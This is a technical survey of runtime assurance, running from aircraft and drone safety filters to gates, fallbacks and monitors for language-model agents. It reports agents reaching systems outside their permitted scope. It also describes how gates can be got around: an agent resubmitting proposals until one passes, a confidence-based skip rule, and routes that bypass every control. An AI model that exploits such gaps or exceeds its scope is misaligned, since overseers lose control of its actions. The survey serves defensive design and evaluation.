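How long the fallback stays in control depends on its purpose. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and quickly return control, from reversionary controllers, which take over for the rest of the job and do it more simply. The refund program is a recovery controller. A plain script that handled the rest of the day's payments from a fixed list would be a reversionary controller.

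### Predicting what the fallback will do

The car's safe set fits in one line of algebra. For an aircraft above mountains, calculating the whole set in advance is usually impractical. The filter can instead test individual states while the system runs. It simulates the backup controller from the state that the primary controller's input would lead to, and accepts the input if the simulated path stays within the constraints and ends somewhere that is safe indefinitely. If $\phi^{u_b}(i; x)$ is the state after $i$ steps of the backup, starting from $x$, the filter requires

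$$\phi^{u_b}(i; x) \in C_A \text{ for } i = 0, \dots, N-1, \quad \text{and} \quad \phi^{u_b}(N; x) \in C_b.$$

The set of safe endings, $C_b$, is called the backup set. Examples include a parked car, a plane circling in clear air, and a spacecraft on an orbit that never comes too close to its neighbour. Even a tiny backup set can be useful, because the filter only has to confirm that the system can reach it.

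Auto GCAS predicts the path of a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a margin. Because the manoeuvre is fixed, the designers could verify it in advance. Pilots also recognised it from their own training, which helped them trust it.

However, prediction makes the filter depend on the model, and small errors grow as the simulation runs further ahead. To account for wind or other disturbances, the filter can calculate every state that disturbances within a stated limit could cause and require all of those states to be safe. The proof then holds only for disturbances within that limit.

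A filter can also intervene too early. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not object if the system waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment to recover. Pilots had little tolerance for errors beyond that. One said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

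### A fallback that nobody has verified

The original Simplex architecture needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe beforehand, which is difficult when the system is complicated. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by having the filter check each backup plan while the system runs. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control.)

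The filter always keeps one checked plan in memory. At each step:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a plan that begins with that command, such as "hold this speed for one second, then brake until the car stops".
3. The filter checks the plan against a model of the system. The plan passes only if the system stays within the constraints throughout, and would still do so if it repeated the plan's last command forever.
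4. If the plan passes, it replaces the one in memory. Otherwise the old plan stays.
5. The system carries out the first command of the plan in memory and deletes it from the plan, unless it is the only one left.

If both controllers produce invalid plans or no plan, the car follows the last valid plan and brakes. The primary controller regains control once a later plan passes the check.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is safe whatever either controller does. They show that, at every step, the plan in memory is safe from the current state. The first plan is assumed to be safe. A new plan replaces the old one only if it passes the filter's check, and after the system carries out a command, the rest of a safe plan is still safe. The proof also assumes that the model is accurate and that the filter never accepts an unsafe plan, so safety depends on the filter's check rather than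 on the backup controller.

The proof would also hold for a useless filter that rejected every new plan. A second theorem therefore shows that the primary controller keeps full control when each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the filter accepts every safe plan. Real components will only approximate the last two conditions. In one case study, neural networks steered a group of F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks ran without the filter, but fifteen crossed with it while staying 1,500 feet apart.

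### Answers that come too late

A correct check can still fail if it takes too long. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, De Niza, Andersson and Moreno kept a small drone inside a virtual fence while a person steered it with a game controller, standing in for an unpredictable learned program. Their filter passed a command if the drone could still be kept inside the fence afterwards, and replaced it otherwise.

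They added a second mechanism to handle timing, which reserves a little processor time at the end of each control period. If no command has arrived by then, a short piece of verified code sends a hover command to the drone. This was essential in the experiments because the filter ran its check with an SMT solver, and the researchers could not guarantee how long the solver would take. When it took too long, the hover command kept the drone inside the fence.

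The late command may still arrive in the next period, but it will be based on old sensor readings. De Niza and colleagues leave it to the designer of each application to decide whether the drone should use it. The designer of a payments filter would face the same choice if another payment went through before a ledger check finished, and it would be sensible to check again.

### Combining a monitor with a backup controller

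A safe set of positions and speeds can't express a rule about order, such as that a drone must collect a parcel before it enters the delivery zone, because whether the drone may enter depends on what it did earlier. A monitor for the rule records whether the drone has collected the parcel, but doesn't account for the drone's momentum. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) points out that a monitor may recognise a coming violation too late for anything to prevent it. For example, a drone without its parcel may be just outside the zone and moving too fast to stop.

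They solve this by defining safety for pairs $(x, q)$, where $x$ is the physical state and $q$ is the state of a monitor for the rule. The safe set consists of pairs from which the backup controller can satisfy the rule forever. Before each step, the primary controller has to supply a sequence of future inputs. The filter simulates the drone and the monitor together and accepts the sequence if it leads back into the safe set without breaking the rule. The drone then carries out the first input, and the filter stores the rest as a way back to the safe set. If the primary controller can't supply such a sequence, the drone follows the stored one and then stays under the backup controller permanently.

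The drone may leave the region that the backup controller can handle, as long as it always has a tested route back. Abate and colleagues prove that this keeps a system without disturbances safe for all time, and they extend the design to systems with disturbances. They restrict it to safety properties because, they argue, guaranteeing that something good eventually happens would essentially require building a controller that achieves it, and they wanted to leave that job to the primary controller. The refund fits this restriction because its deadline makes it a safety property and the fallback can pay it.

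### When several fallbacks are needed at once

Most machines face more than one hazard. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) present a programming framework for building a robot's software from modules, each with its own primary controller, safe controller and switch. They used it to build a drone surveillance system that included untrusted components from other suppliers. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) describes a version for the Robot Operating System, a common software platform for robots.

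One of its case studies simulates two delivery robots with three monitors:

| Danger | What the safe controller does |
|---|---|
| Low battery | Drives to the charging station |
| Leaving the permitted area | Skips to the next destination |
| Collision with the other robot | Makes one robot wait |

If several monitors report danger at once, the software responds to the collision risk first, then the area boundary, then the battery. Programmers have to set this order by hand. It determines which fallback runs, but doesn't guarantee that the fallback follows the other rules. For instance, a robot that waits for its neighbour could use up the charge it needs to reach the charging station.

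Hobbs and colleagues describe the same problem in aircraft. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid hitting the ground by flying into a forbidden zone. A single system that takes every hazard into account can choose a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to build and verify.

The payments assistant has such a conflict too. If the user revokes its access at noon, including its access to payments, and the refund is still unpaid, the refund program would break the revocation rule by running at 16:30. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a revocation cancels the refund or only stops the assistant from handling it.

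### Evidence that the filter itself is safe

The filter itself also needs assurance, which Hobbs and colleagues define as justified confidence that a system works as intended, based on evidence from its development. Engineers have to show that the fallback keeps the system in the safe set, that the software implements the design, and that the model resembles the actual machine closely enough.

Engineers can divide a safety proof by giving each component a contract. In ground collision avoidance, the navigation system might guarantee a position accurate to a certain distance. The prediction software might assume that accuracy and guarantee a correct path, and the switch might assume a correct path and guarantee a timely recovery. If each component meets its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold, the aircraft avoids the ground. If the position is less accurate than guaranteed, the proofs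 that depend on it no longer apply.

A filter can also cause accidents. If a navigation fault made Auto GCAS mistake up for down, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Auto GCAS doesn't start a manoeuvre during refuelling or landing, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. A payments gate should usually do the opposite and refuse the payment when its data fails. Neither response is safe for every system, so designers need to justify the one they choose.

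### The four approaches compared

The table sets runtime assurance beside the three other approaches, with runtime enforcement in a column of its own.

| | Access control | Runtime verification | Runtime enforcement | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | May this principal do this to this resource? | Does the run so far satisfy the specification? | What may take effect if the run is to satisfy the specification? | What input keeps the whole system able to stay safe? |
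| Input | Request, identity, permissions, sometimes other facts | Specification and trace | Specification, trace and proposed action | Current state and desired input |
| Output | Permit or deny | Satisfied, violated or inconclusive | The action, a replacement or a block | The desired input or a safe one |
| Model of the system | Not needed | Not needed for a basic monitor | Needed if delays or outside events can break the rule | Needed |
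| Fallback | Not needed | Not needed | Only a refusal that does no harm | A backup controller, or proof that a safe input always exists |
| Evidence | The policy is right and every request passes the check | The monitor matches the specification and receives accurate events | The same, and no action bypasses the gate | The same, and the fallback works and the model fits reality |

The entries describe typical cases, and a payment cap is close to the boundary between two columns. If a refused payment harms nobody and only the assistant can spend the money, then refusing is an adequate fallback, the safe set is every total up to $1,000, and an enforcement gate backed by good evidence already provides assurance. This does not hold for the refund, because doing nothing is no longer safe.

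A product can also have most of what the last column lists and still fall short. For example, a gate with a well-tested backup may switch to it too late if nothing specifies when the backup stops working.

### Why the terms don't line up

Authors don't use these four names consistently. Goodloe defines a monitor as narrowly as the table does, but he also presents Simplex, in which the system switches to a conservative component after a violation, as a pattern for runtime verification. De Niza and colleagues call their drone's protection runtime assurance in one place and a runtime verification scheme in another.

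The name "runtime assurance" is also older than some of its present uses. In the early 2000s, the developers of Java-MaC, a tool that monitored Java programs against formal specifications, called it a run-time assurance tool, although it had no backup controller like the one in Simplex. Some researchers still use the name for monitoring. *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement*, a page on computer scientist Sebastian Junges's website, describes enforcement as going further than runtime assurance because enforcement restricts a system's actions instead of only observing them. The table uses the opposite order, in which assurance requires more than enforcement.

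Part of the confusion comes from separate fields arriving at the same idea and naming it differently. Hobbs and colleagues list active safety, emergency braking, sandboxing and conflict resolution as other names for runtime assurance, and reinforcement learning researchers call it shielding. The names of components also conflict. Mehmood and colleagues call the backup the "baseline controller", while Hobbs and colleagues report that others have used that name for the primary controller. Someone who reads that a product offers runtime assurance therefore has to find out whether it can act before harm occurs, what it does when it acts, and what evidence supports that response.

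### When runtime assurance is the wrong choice

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance in two situations. The first is when engineers can use a simple controller instead, or can thoroughly test or verify the primary controller. The second is when failure would endanger neither safety nor the mission, since a runtime assurance filter may then be a needless complication. The filter adds cost, parts that can break, certification evidence to collect and places to attack. Hobbs and colleagues recommend considering runtime assurance for critical systems that need a complex controller which nobody can certify by ordinary means, and even then they don't treat the filter as a reason to neglect the quality of the primary controller.

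By that standard, a company whose assistant only pays the same rent on the first of each month would be better off with a bank standing order.

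## Applying runtime assurance to language-model agents

Engineers can build filters for cars and aircraft because they can calculate what braking or pulling up will do. An agent that edits databases or sends email has no equivalent action. To use the same design, its developer has to choose a fallback, identify the states from which it still works, and show that the gate starts it in time. Several papers from 2026 propose ways to do parts of this.

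### What an agent can fall back on

Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 supplier records from an old database to a new one, in batches of 100. It copies each batch and then deletes it from the old database. The company's payment software reads only the old database until the agent changes a setting at the end. After six batches, the agent proposes a command that would delete a protected table, and the gate correctly blocks it. If the agent now stops, the payment software can't find 600 suppliers and their invoices go unpaid.

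In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish safe failures, such as a faulty train stopping, from unsafe ones. Refusing a single payment is usually a safe failure, but halting this migration is unsafe. The table compares five fallbacks.

| Fallback | In the half-finished migration | What makes it trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leaves the records split between two databases | Evidence that the present state can last without harm |
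| Stop the agent | The same, and may leave a table locked | Every state the agent can reach is safe to leave, including locks and open connections |
| Undo | Copies 600 records back, and may overwrite newer changes | A tested restore, and nothing outside has yet acted on the change |
| Ask a person | Leaves suppliers unpaid until someone answers | A qualified person who will answer before the delay does harm |
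| Run a fixed script | Finishes the move or reverses it | Tests from every state in which it may start, and no input from the agent |

Undoing an action works best before anyone outside has responded to it. For example, Tether discards the file changes made by a refused command. Once a supplier has received a payment, the company that sent it needs the supplier's cooperation to reverse it.

An agent can get a person's approval only if someone is available. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes that each company name a qualified reviewer, set a response deadline and limit the reviewer's queue. If nobody can answer in time, the agent must wait or stop, and silence never counts as approval. But waiting is also a fallback, and in the migration it does harm. *ADMITBench*, a benchmark by Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) for language models that advise industrial plants, similarly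 counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions. It can use a simulator to check an action's consequences over a period the tested model can't shorten. Misra and colleagues say they borrow runtime assurance's separation of proposer and checker, but not its formal guarantees.

Suppose a fixed script takes two minutes to copy each batch back, and the company's payment run begins at 06:00. After the agent has moved six batches, the script must start by 05:48 to finish in time. A seventh batch would bring that deadline forward to 05:46, so the gate may allow it only if the agent will finish moving it by 05:46. The states that leave the script enough time form the safe set from runtime assurance, with batches and minutes in place of distance and speed. The tests must also cover interruptions halfway through a batch.

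The agent could instead copy all 1,000 records without deleting any, compare the two databases, change the setting and delete the old records last. It could then stop safely at any point before changing the setting, because the old database would still be complete. The gate can enforce this order by forbidding deletion until the comparison has succeeded.

### Trying again until something passes

Most agents try again after a refusal, and FORGE's explanations helped agents correct their calls. But retrying is dangerous if the check can make mistakes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical preprint from September, shows that a low error rate per proposal doesn't ensure a low error rate per decision.

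Suppose a check passes each unsafe proposal with probability 5 per cent, and an agent keeps submitting unsafe proposals until one passes and takes effect. The formula for misses over a long run then applies within a single step. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe proposal passes is 40 per cent for ten proposals and 92 per cent for fifty. This can happen without any bad intent if the agent keeps trying different proposals.

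The figures change if the errors aren't independent. If the check always errs on all ten proposals together, the chance of at least one error in a run stays at 5 per cent. If it never errs on more than one proposal in the same run, the chance is 50 per cent. A developer who has measured only the 5 per cent error rate per proposal can't tell which case applies.

### Certifying a whole set of actions

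Wan and colleagues' remedy is for the gate to work out a set of acceptable actions, $\hat A$, independently of what the model proposes. They call an action viable if it keeps to the rules and leaves the fallback able to take over. The gate's set is sound if every action in it is viable. If even one isn't, some agent might choose exactly that one. Wan and colleagues prove that

$$\max_{\text{agents}} P(\text{a non-viable proposal takes effect}) = P\big(\hat A \not\subseteq A_{\text{viable}}(x)\big),$$

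where $x$ is the true state and $A_{\text{viable}}(x)$ contains the actions that are viable in it. The maximum covers every possible agent, including one that knows both the true state and the gate's set. A non-viable action may still turn out to be harmless, since all it lacks is an argument that it is safe.

The payment cap fits this scheme well. If a supplier has received $700 today, the set contains every payment to that supplier of up to $300, and the agent gains nothing by proposing $400 fifty times. A judge for personal data also defines a set, which contains every email the judge would pass. At least one possible email almost certainly contains personal data and passes, so the probability on the right is close to 1, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee against an agent that keeps rewording. A developer could get a sound set by limiting the agent's choice, for example to ten fixed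 templates that the gate fills with order numbers and dates from the company's records.

The result assumes complete mediation, meaning that nothing bypasses the gate and the fallback runs whenever a proposal isn't in the set. It also assumes that the agent can't add actions to the set. A rule that skips the check when the agent reports high confidence would break this assumption, because the agent can always report it. The result still holds if the agent's suggestions are used to remove actions from the set.

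### A bound for the whole run

The gate often doesn't know the exact state. Suppose the bank's records lag, and the supplier has received either $700 or $750 today. The gate can then certify only payments that are viable in both cases, which means payments of up to $250. For a run of $T$ steps, Wan and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

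The three terms cover different failures:

- $\Gamma$ is the largest probability that the true state ever falls outside the range that the gate considers possible.
- $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest probability that, at step $t$, the gate's set includes an action that isn't viable throughout that range.
- $\eta$ is the largest probability that the safety argument made at design time fails, including the argument for the fallback.

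If the gate computes its set exactly, every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero. With invented values of 1 per cent for $\Gamma$ and 0.5 per cent for $\eta$, the chance of a violation is at most 1.5 per cent, however many proposals the model makes. If the computation instead has a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each of 200 steps, the bound rises by 20 percentage points. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic check, so that only the gate's estimate of the state is statistical.

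As with other runtime assurance filters, a company could replace the model without repeating the safety argument, even during a run, provided the estimate of the state is reliable for every agent. A worse model would then only cause more refusals. Calibrating a threshold on runs of one agent doesn't by itself ensure that the estimate is reliable for others, which limits how much conformal risk control can help.

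The theorem assumes the viable actions are known, so someone still has to work them out for a mailbox or a database. It also covers only one gate. If email and payments have separate gates, the developer can't simply apply the bound to each and add the results.

### When the gate can't tell two situations apart

A company's assistant proposes to send a salary file to a personal email address. This is allowed if the address belongs to the employee who asked for the file, but not if it belongs to an outsider. The gate can examine the address, the display name and earlier messages, but an outsider can imitate most of these.

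Wan and colleagues prove a limit on every gate in this position:

$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

- $\bar\alpha$ limits the risk: if the address is an outsider's, the gate's set contains a non-viable action with probability at most $\bar\alpha$.
- $\beta$ limits the false blocks: if the address is the employee's, the set leaves out this email with probability at most $\beta$. The gate's usefulness is $1-\beta$.
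- $\delta$ measures how well the gate's evidence separates the two cases. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of any observation, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the gate can always tell them apart.

If the address is an outsider's, the gate allows the email with probability at most $\bar\alpha$. Replacing it with the employee's address raises the probability of any decision by at most $\delta$, so the gate allows the legitimate email with probability at most $\bar\alpha + \delta$.

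Suppose the gate can barely distinguish the addresses, with $\delta = 0.10$, and the company accepts a 5 per cent risk. Then $\beta$ is at least $1 - 0.05 - 0.10 = 0.85$, so the gate lets through at most 15 per cent of the legitimate emails. The judge has the same trade-off between false blocks and misses, but calculating this bound requires only $\delta$, not a full table of frequencies.

As with the judge, only new evidence can raise $\delta$. If the staff directory lists employees' personal addresses, a lookup might bring $\delta$ close to 1. Without such a source, the company can send salary files only to company addresses, so that the doubtful case never arises. It can also choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as sending a link that opens only with an employee's login, or use the fallback and hold the email.

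### Changing an agent's authority during a task

Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract is a template for deciding when an agent may proceed. It records what the agent may do alone, which components may handle which tasks, who reviews decisions and what evidence the system must keep. It also lists mandatory conditions. If one fails or is unchecked, the agent can't act, however good its other scores are. The system must then retry, switch to another component, ask a person, hold or stop. For example, an agent preparing a medication order from an out-of-date list must refresh the list and then get a clinician's approval.

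Zabolotnii tested the mandatory conditions on 87 harmful and 87 harmless code changes and compared them with a software vendor's example of a weighted risk score. The score gave its three warnings weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and refused an action at a total of 0.6, so no single warning was enough. It let through 80 of the harmful changes. The mandatory conditions let through 7 at first, and none after he revised one of the checks in response. However, a weighted score made the same decisions as the mandatory conditions when its threshold was no higher than its smallest weight, because any one warning was then enough to refuse a change.

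A harder test used 79 harmful changes that another company's language model wrote without seeing the checks. Of these, 35 passed. The detectors were designed to catch 62 of the 79, and 16 of those 62 passed. The adjusted weighted score let through the same changes, because no way of combining detectors can catch a change they all miss.

The contract names fallbacks and requires someone to be responsible for them, but it doesn't construct them. It defines holding as keeping the system in a safe state, but the company still has to find one. None of the 24 simulated episodes in a later test required holding. Zabolotnii calls the contract a design proposition that doesn't prove safety, and warns that refusing by default can itself delay medical care or deny people a service.

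An agent's authority can also become outdated even if the agent doesn't change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that its owner evaluated under certain market conditions. If the market becomes much more volatile, that evaluation no longer justifies letting the agent trade alone. The system might then lower the agent's position limits, require approval for each trade or restrict it to recommendations. The system can restore the agent's authority later, up to a ceiling that the owner sets.

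Every change in authority gets a new version number, so that the system can catch approvals that expire between the decision and the action. Suppose an agent's order is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. If new evidence then lowers the trading limit and creates version 42, the gate at the end of the queue rejects the order.

Reducing an agent's authority doesn't deal with commitments it has already made. If the agent holds a position that is losing money, restricting it to recommendations may be as harmful as stopping the migration halfway. Someone would need a safe way to close the position. Shajari tested the system with a simulated broker and doesn't claim that the results extend to other fields.

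### Checking against physics or by a panel

In engineering, a trusted model of the system often exists already. GURU (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) automates tasks such as aerodynamic simulation and screening satellites for collisions. Language models translate people's requests into a structured format, and specialised learned models propose actions. A rules engine checks the proposals for correct units, permitted ranges and safety limits. If an action breaks a rule, the engine can block it, rank it lower, start a defined fallback or refer the action to a person. Validated physics software or another validated algorithm makes the final decision.

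Grosvenor and colleagues present this as the Simplex architecture applied across a hierarchy, with the validated software as the trusted tier. But a simulator can't always replace a backup controller. If it predicts that a command will overheat a reactor, a controller is still needed to cool the reactor. Parts of GURU's reactor control are still research goals. The reported test of the rules engine also measured quality more than safety. Without the rules, a measure of how well GURU's grids captured the air close to an aircraft's surface fell from 98 to 85 per cent.

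*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a Simplex layer with a verified safe controller, for vehicles and robots. Both designs rely on physics that engineers can model, but nobody has a comparable model of how people will respond to an agent's email.

Semantic Quorum Assurance (He and Yu, 2026) is designed for cloud administration, where an authorised and well-formed command can still be disastrous. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looking for disk space finds a folder called `/backups/active/`. It takes "active" to mean backups still in progress and deletes the contents, which were the only copies from which the company could restore its database.

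To prevent this, a panel of two, four or seven language models reviews each proposed change along with the evidence for it. The models come from different families and take different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. None of them can change the system. The more damage a change could do, the more approval it needs, and some roles have a veto. A separate gate checks the signed votes before applying the change.

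He and Yu tested the panel on synthetic scenarios, leaving ambiguous ones out of the main results:

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Adding reviewers isn't enough if they make the same mistakes, though the small model may also have been a weaker reviewer. In a separate simulation, He and Yu varied only the correlation between the mixed panel's errors. The panel's rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.1 per cent with uncorrelated errors to 8.4 per cent with fully correlated ones. He and Yu say the method doesn't guarantee safety. Even with an unsafe-approval rate of 0.3 per cent, an agent that makes fifty unsafe proposals has about a 14 per cent chance of getting at least one approved, if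 errors on different proposals are independent.

When the panel refuses a change, the system stays as it was. This is the right fallback for the backups, but in the half-finished migration it would leave 600 suppliers missing from the payment software.

GURU comes closest to runtime assurance, in applications with validated physics and a defined fallback. The other three mainly specify when to withhold permission, and the developer has to supply most of what else runtime assurance requires.

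| Proposal | Fallback | System model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime Assurance Contracts | Named, with an owner, but left to the company to build | None that predicts what happens next | Constructed cases, mostly changes to code |
| Assurance-conditioned authorization | Reduced authority | Links between evidence and authority | Tests with one simulated broker |
| GURU | Defined separately for each application | Validated physics or algorithms | Engineering results, with reactor control unfinished |
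| Semantic Quorum Assurance | Leave the system unchanged | A snapshot of the system and conditions to preserve | Synthetic scenarios |

### Layers of protection

A developer can combine several imperfect checks. Bloomfield and Rushby take nuclear power as their model. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system takes over if it crosses those bounds. The strong safety claim depends only on the shutdown system. The other two systems reduce the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

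Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives their combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. If they do, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would both fail on the same demand once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible test could establish such independence. Some situations are hard to interpret and may cause both systems to fail at once.

They therefore want the last layer to be an assured guard, which uses conventional software and no machine learning. A guard that keeps a drone inside a virtual fence can meet this standard, because ordinary navigation equipment can determine the drone's position. A guard that protects pedestrians from a self-driving car usually can't, because it needs machine learning to detect them. Similarly, an assured guard can enforce the payment cap but usually can't enforce the personal-data rule, because detecting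 personal data usually takes machine learning.

Bloomfield and Rushby are sceptical of guardrails inside a language model, because if the model misreads a situation, its guardrails rely on the same misreading. Such guardrails may still help, but nobody can show how much. External checks with their own source of information can give weak assurance, so Bloomfield and Rushby ask model developers to provide ways to connect such checks to their models.

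For the payments assistant, the first layer could be a judge that looks for suspicious invoices, and the second could be the gate that enforces the cap. The third could be a separate bank account that holds $5,000 and can't be overdrawn. Even if both software layers fail, the assistant can't spend more than the account holds.

### Tasks without a clear safe state

The last layer requires a definition of which states are safe. Bloomfield and Rushby note that tolerating faults depends on well-defined safety requirements, because without them a guard can't detect an error. Engineers can anticipate the hazards of a system with a specific function, but for a general-purpose model they would have to consider every task it might perform and every setting in which someone might use it.

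Suppose a user asks an agent to settle a dispute with a supplier. The agent offers a discount, and then the gate stops the agent. The supplier may accept the offer, take the silence as a refusal or start legal action. The outcome depends partly on what the supplier now believes, and no script can restore the supplier's earlier beliefs. A person could take over the negotiation, but would have to start from the offer already made.

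Learning from incidents may also be too slow. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an example of a system that fails seriously once per million uses. The cause might be 100 faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, or 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion. After a billion uses, the operator will have seen all the faults in the first system but only about 1 per cent of those in the second. An agent with open-ended tasks may well resemble the second system, where fixing each fault as it appears would make little difference.

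One response is to divide the work. For vehicles, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several simple guards, each for a narrow range of driving conditions, with an assured detector to choose between them. A company could similarly let its agent perform a few defined operations, such as paying an invoice or copying a batch of records, and build a fallback for each. The agent could draft an offer to a supplier, but a person would decide whether to send it. This gives the layered design a firm basis for each operation, but the agent can do less on its own.

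If a company can't divide the work in this way, it must rely more on recovering from failures. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this where some failures are tolerable, but not where the harm is irreversible. An occasional badly worded email might be tolerable, but deleting the only backup would cause irreversible harm.

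## Testing whether the controls work

If a company puts a gate in front of its payments assistant, testing the gate by itself with a list of payments to allow or refuse won't show how the assistant reacts to a refusal or whether every payment reaches the gate. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) mapped 262 papers on validating agents and argued that the evidence has to come from whole runs, because failures often arise from the way the model, its memory, its tools and its users interact. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with whether an agent stays valid over time, for example after an update.

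### What to measure

| Measure | What to count for the payments assistant |
|---|---|
| Misses | Forbidden payments that go through, as a share of those proposed |
| False blocks | Allowed payments that the gate stops, as a share of those proposed |
| Task completion | Invoices paid correctly and on time, with and without the gate |
| Delay | Extra time per task, including retries and waiting for people |
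| Burden on users | Questions and alarms that people have to deal with |
| Coverage | Routes to the bank account, and which of them a check covers |

A gate that blocks every action has no misses, so a miss rate means little without the false-block rate. Task completion needs to be measured separately, because the assistant may recover from a false block or give up after a correct one.

Even correct blocks can burden users. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates for tool calls. On airline tasks, 61 per cent of the system's 226 blocks occurred because the agent lacked the customer's confirmation. On retail tasks, 84 per cent of 208 blocks occurred for the same reason. Each of these blocks may lead the agent to ask the customer another question.

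Some researchers combine misses and false blocks into one score, the share of all cases that the system decided correctly. This score depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless cases. If 10 of 10,000 tasks are harmful, a gate that allows every task scores 99.9 per cent.

### Routes around the gate

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes a model's decision can take to an effect, and eight arrangements of controls around an agent. Their tool runs a fixed set of actions and compares the control's records with those from the operating system's kernel. It classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something else, such as a network filter.

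A control's position also limits the information it has. A gateway between the agent and its tools can read a payment's recipient and amount only if the payment passes through it. A monitor in the kernel can observe nearly every action but not the content of messages, so it couldn't apply the payment cap. According to Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, five of the 15 routes bypass every arrangement without a control in the kernel. Their test actions covered only four routes, so most of the analysis still needs experimental confirmation.

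*ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules in the operating system. In a benchmark designed to include hard-to-observe violations, the system caught 77.2 per cent of violations, while three common kinds of control caught 34 to 40 per cent. Those three controls caught almost none of the violations that happened inside another program.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached systems outside their permitted scope, so developers need to test complete mediation instead of assuming it.

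### False alarms when harm is rare

On one benchmark, Tether blocked every attack it could trace and had a false-positive rate of 2.3 per cent. Suppose a company uses a monitor with the same rates on 10,000 tasks, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches all 10, and the number of false alarms is about

$$9{,}990 \times 0.023 \approx 230.$$

Only 10 of the 240 alarms, or 4 per cent, would then be real. On the benchmark, 199 of Tether's 204 alarms were real, because almost half of the runs were attacks. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, but nearly every alarm the company's staff received would be false. If each alarm took five minutes to review, they would need 20 hours to find the 10 harmful tasks. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

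Other monitors would produce many more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors raised alarms on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. At that rate, there would be over 2,900 false alarms here.

### What a test with no misses establishes

A monitor that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate is $p$, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence makes this probability 5 per cent:

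$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Sistla and colleagues report no misses in 199 attacks within Tether's scope on MonitoringBenchHonest, so the true miss rate could be as high as 3/199, or about 1.5 per cent. For the 145 attacks on LinuxArena, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 2.1 per cent. To establish a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 attacks without a miss.

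These limits apply only to attacks like those in the benchmark. They don't cover the runs that Sistla and colleagues excluded, or an attacker who studies the monitor to find a gap. If several test runs attempt much the same attack, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials, so the true limit is higher.

### Why published scores don't form a ranking

The headline results of several systems are not directly comparable because they measure different things. AgentSpec stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions, and 1.0 per cent of prompt injection attacks succeeded against Progent. Tether's 100 per cent covers recorded attacks within its scope, while Agent-C's 100 per cent is the share of customer-service runs that obeyed formal rules.

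A gate's false alarm rate can be much higher per task than per call. If a gate wrongly blocks 1 per cent of calls and a task takes 20 calls, it interrupts about 18 per cent of harmless tasks, assuming independent errors. Li and colleagues counted a harmless run as a false alarm if a system reported any violation in it, so their figures aren't comparable with rates per call.

The same system can also do well on one benchmark and badly on another. In FORGE's tests of the FIDES policy on AgentDojo, 0.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. But FIDES was one of the three controls that caught at most 40 per cent of violations in ActPlane's benchmark.

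Using the same benchmark and model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Without the defence under test, attacks on gpt-4o in AgentDojo succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time in Progent's experiment and 14.1 per cent in FORGE's. One difference is that FORGE's developers repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, even in the baseline.

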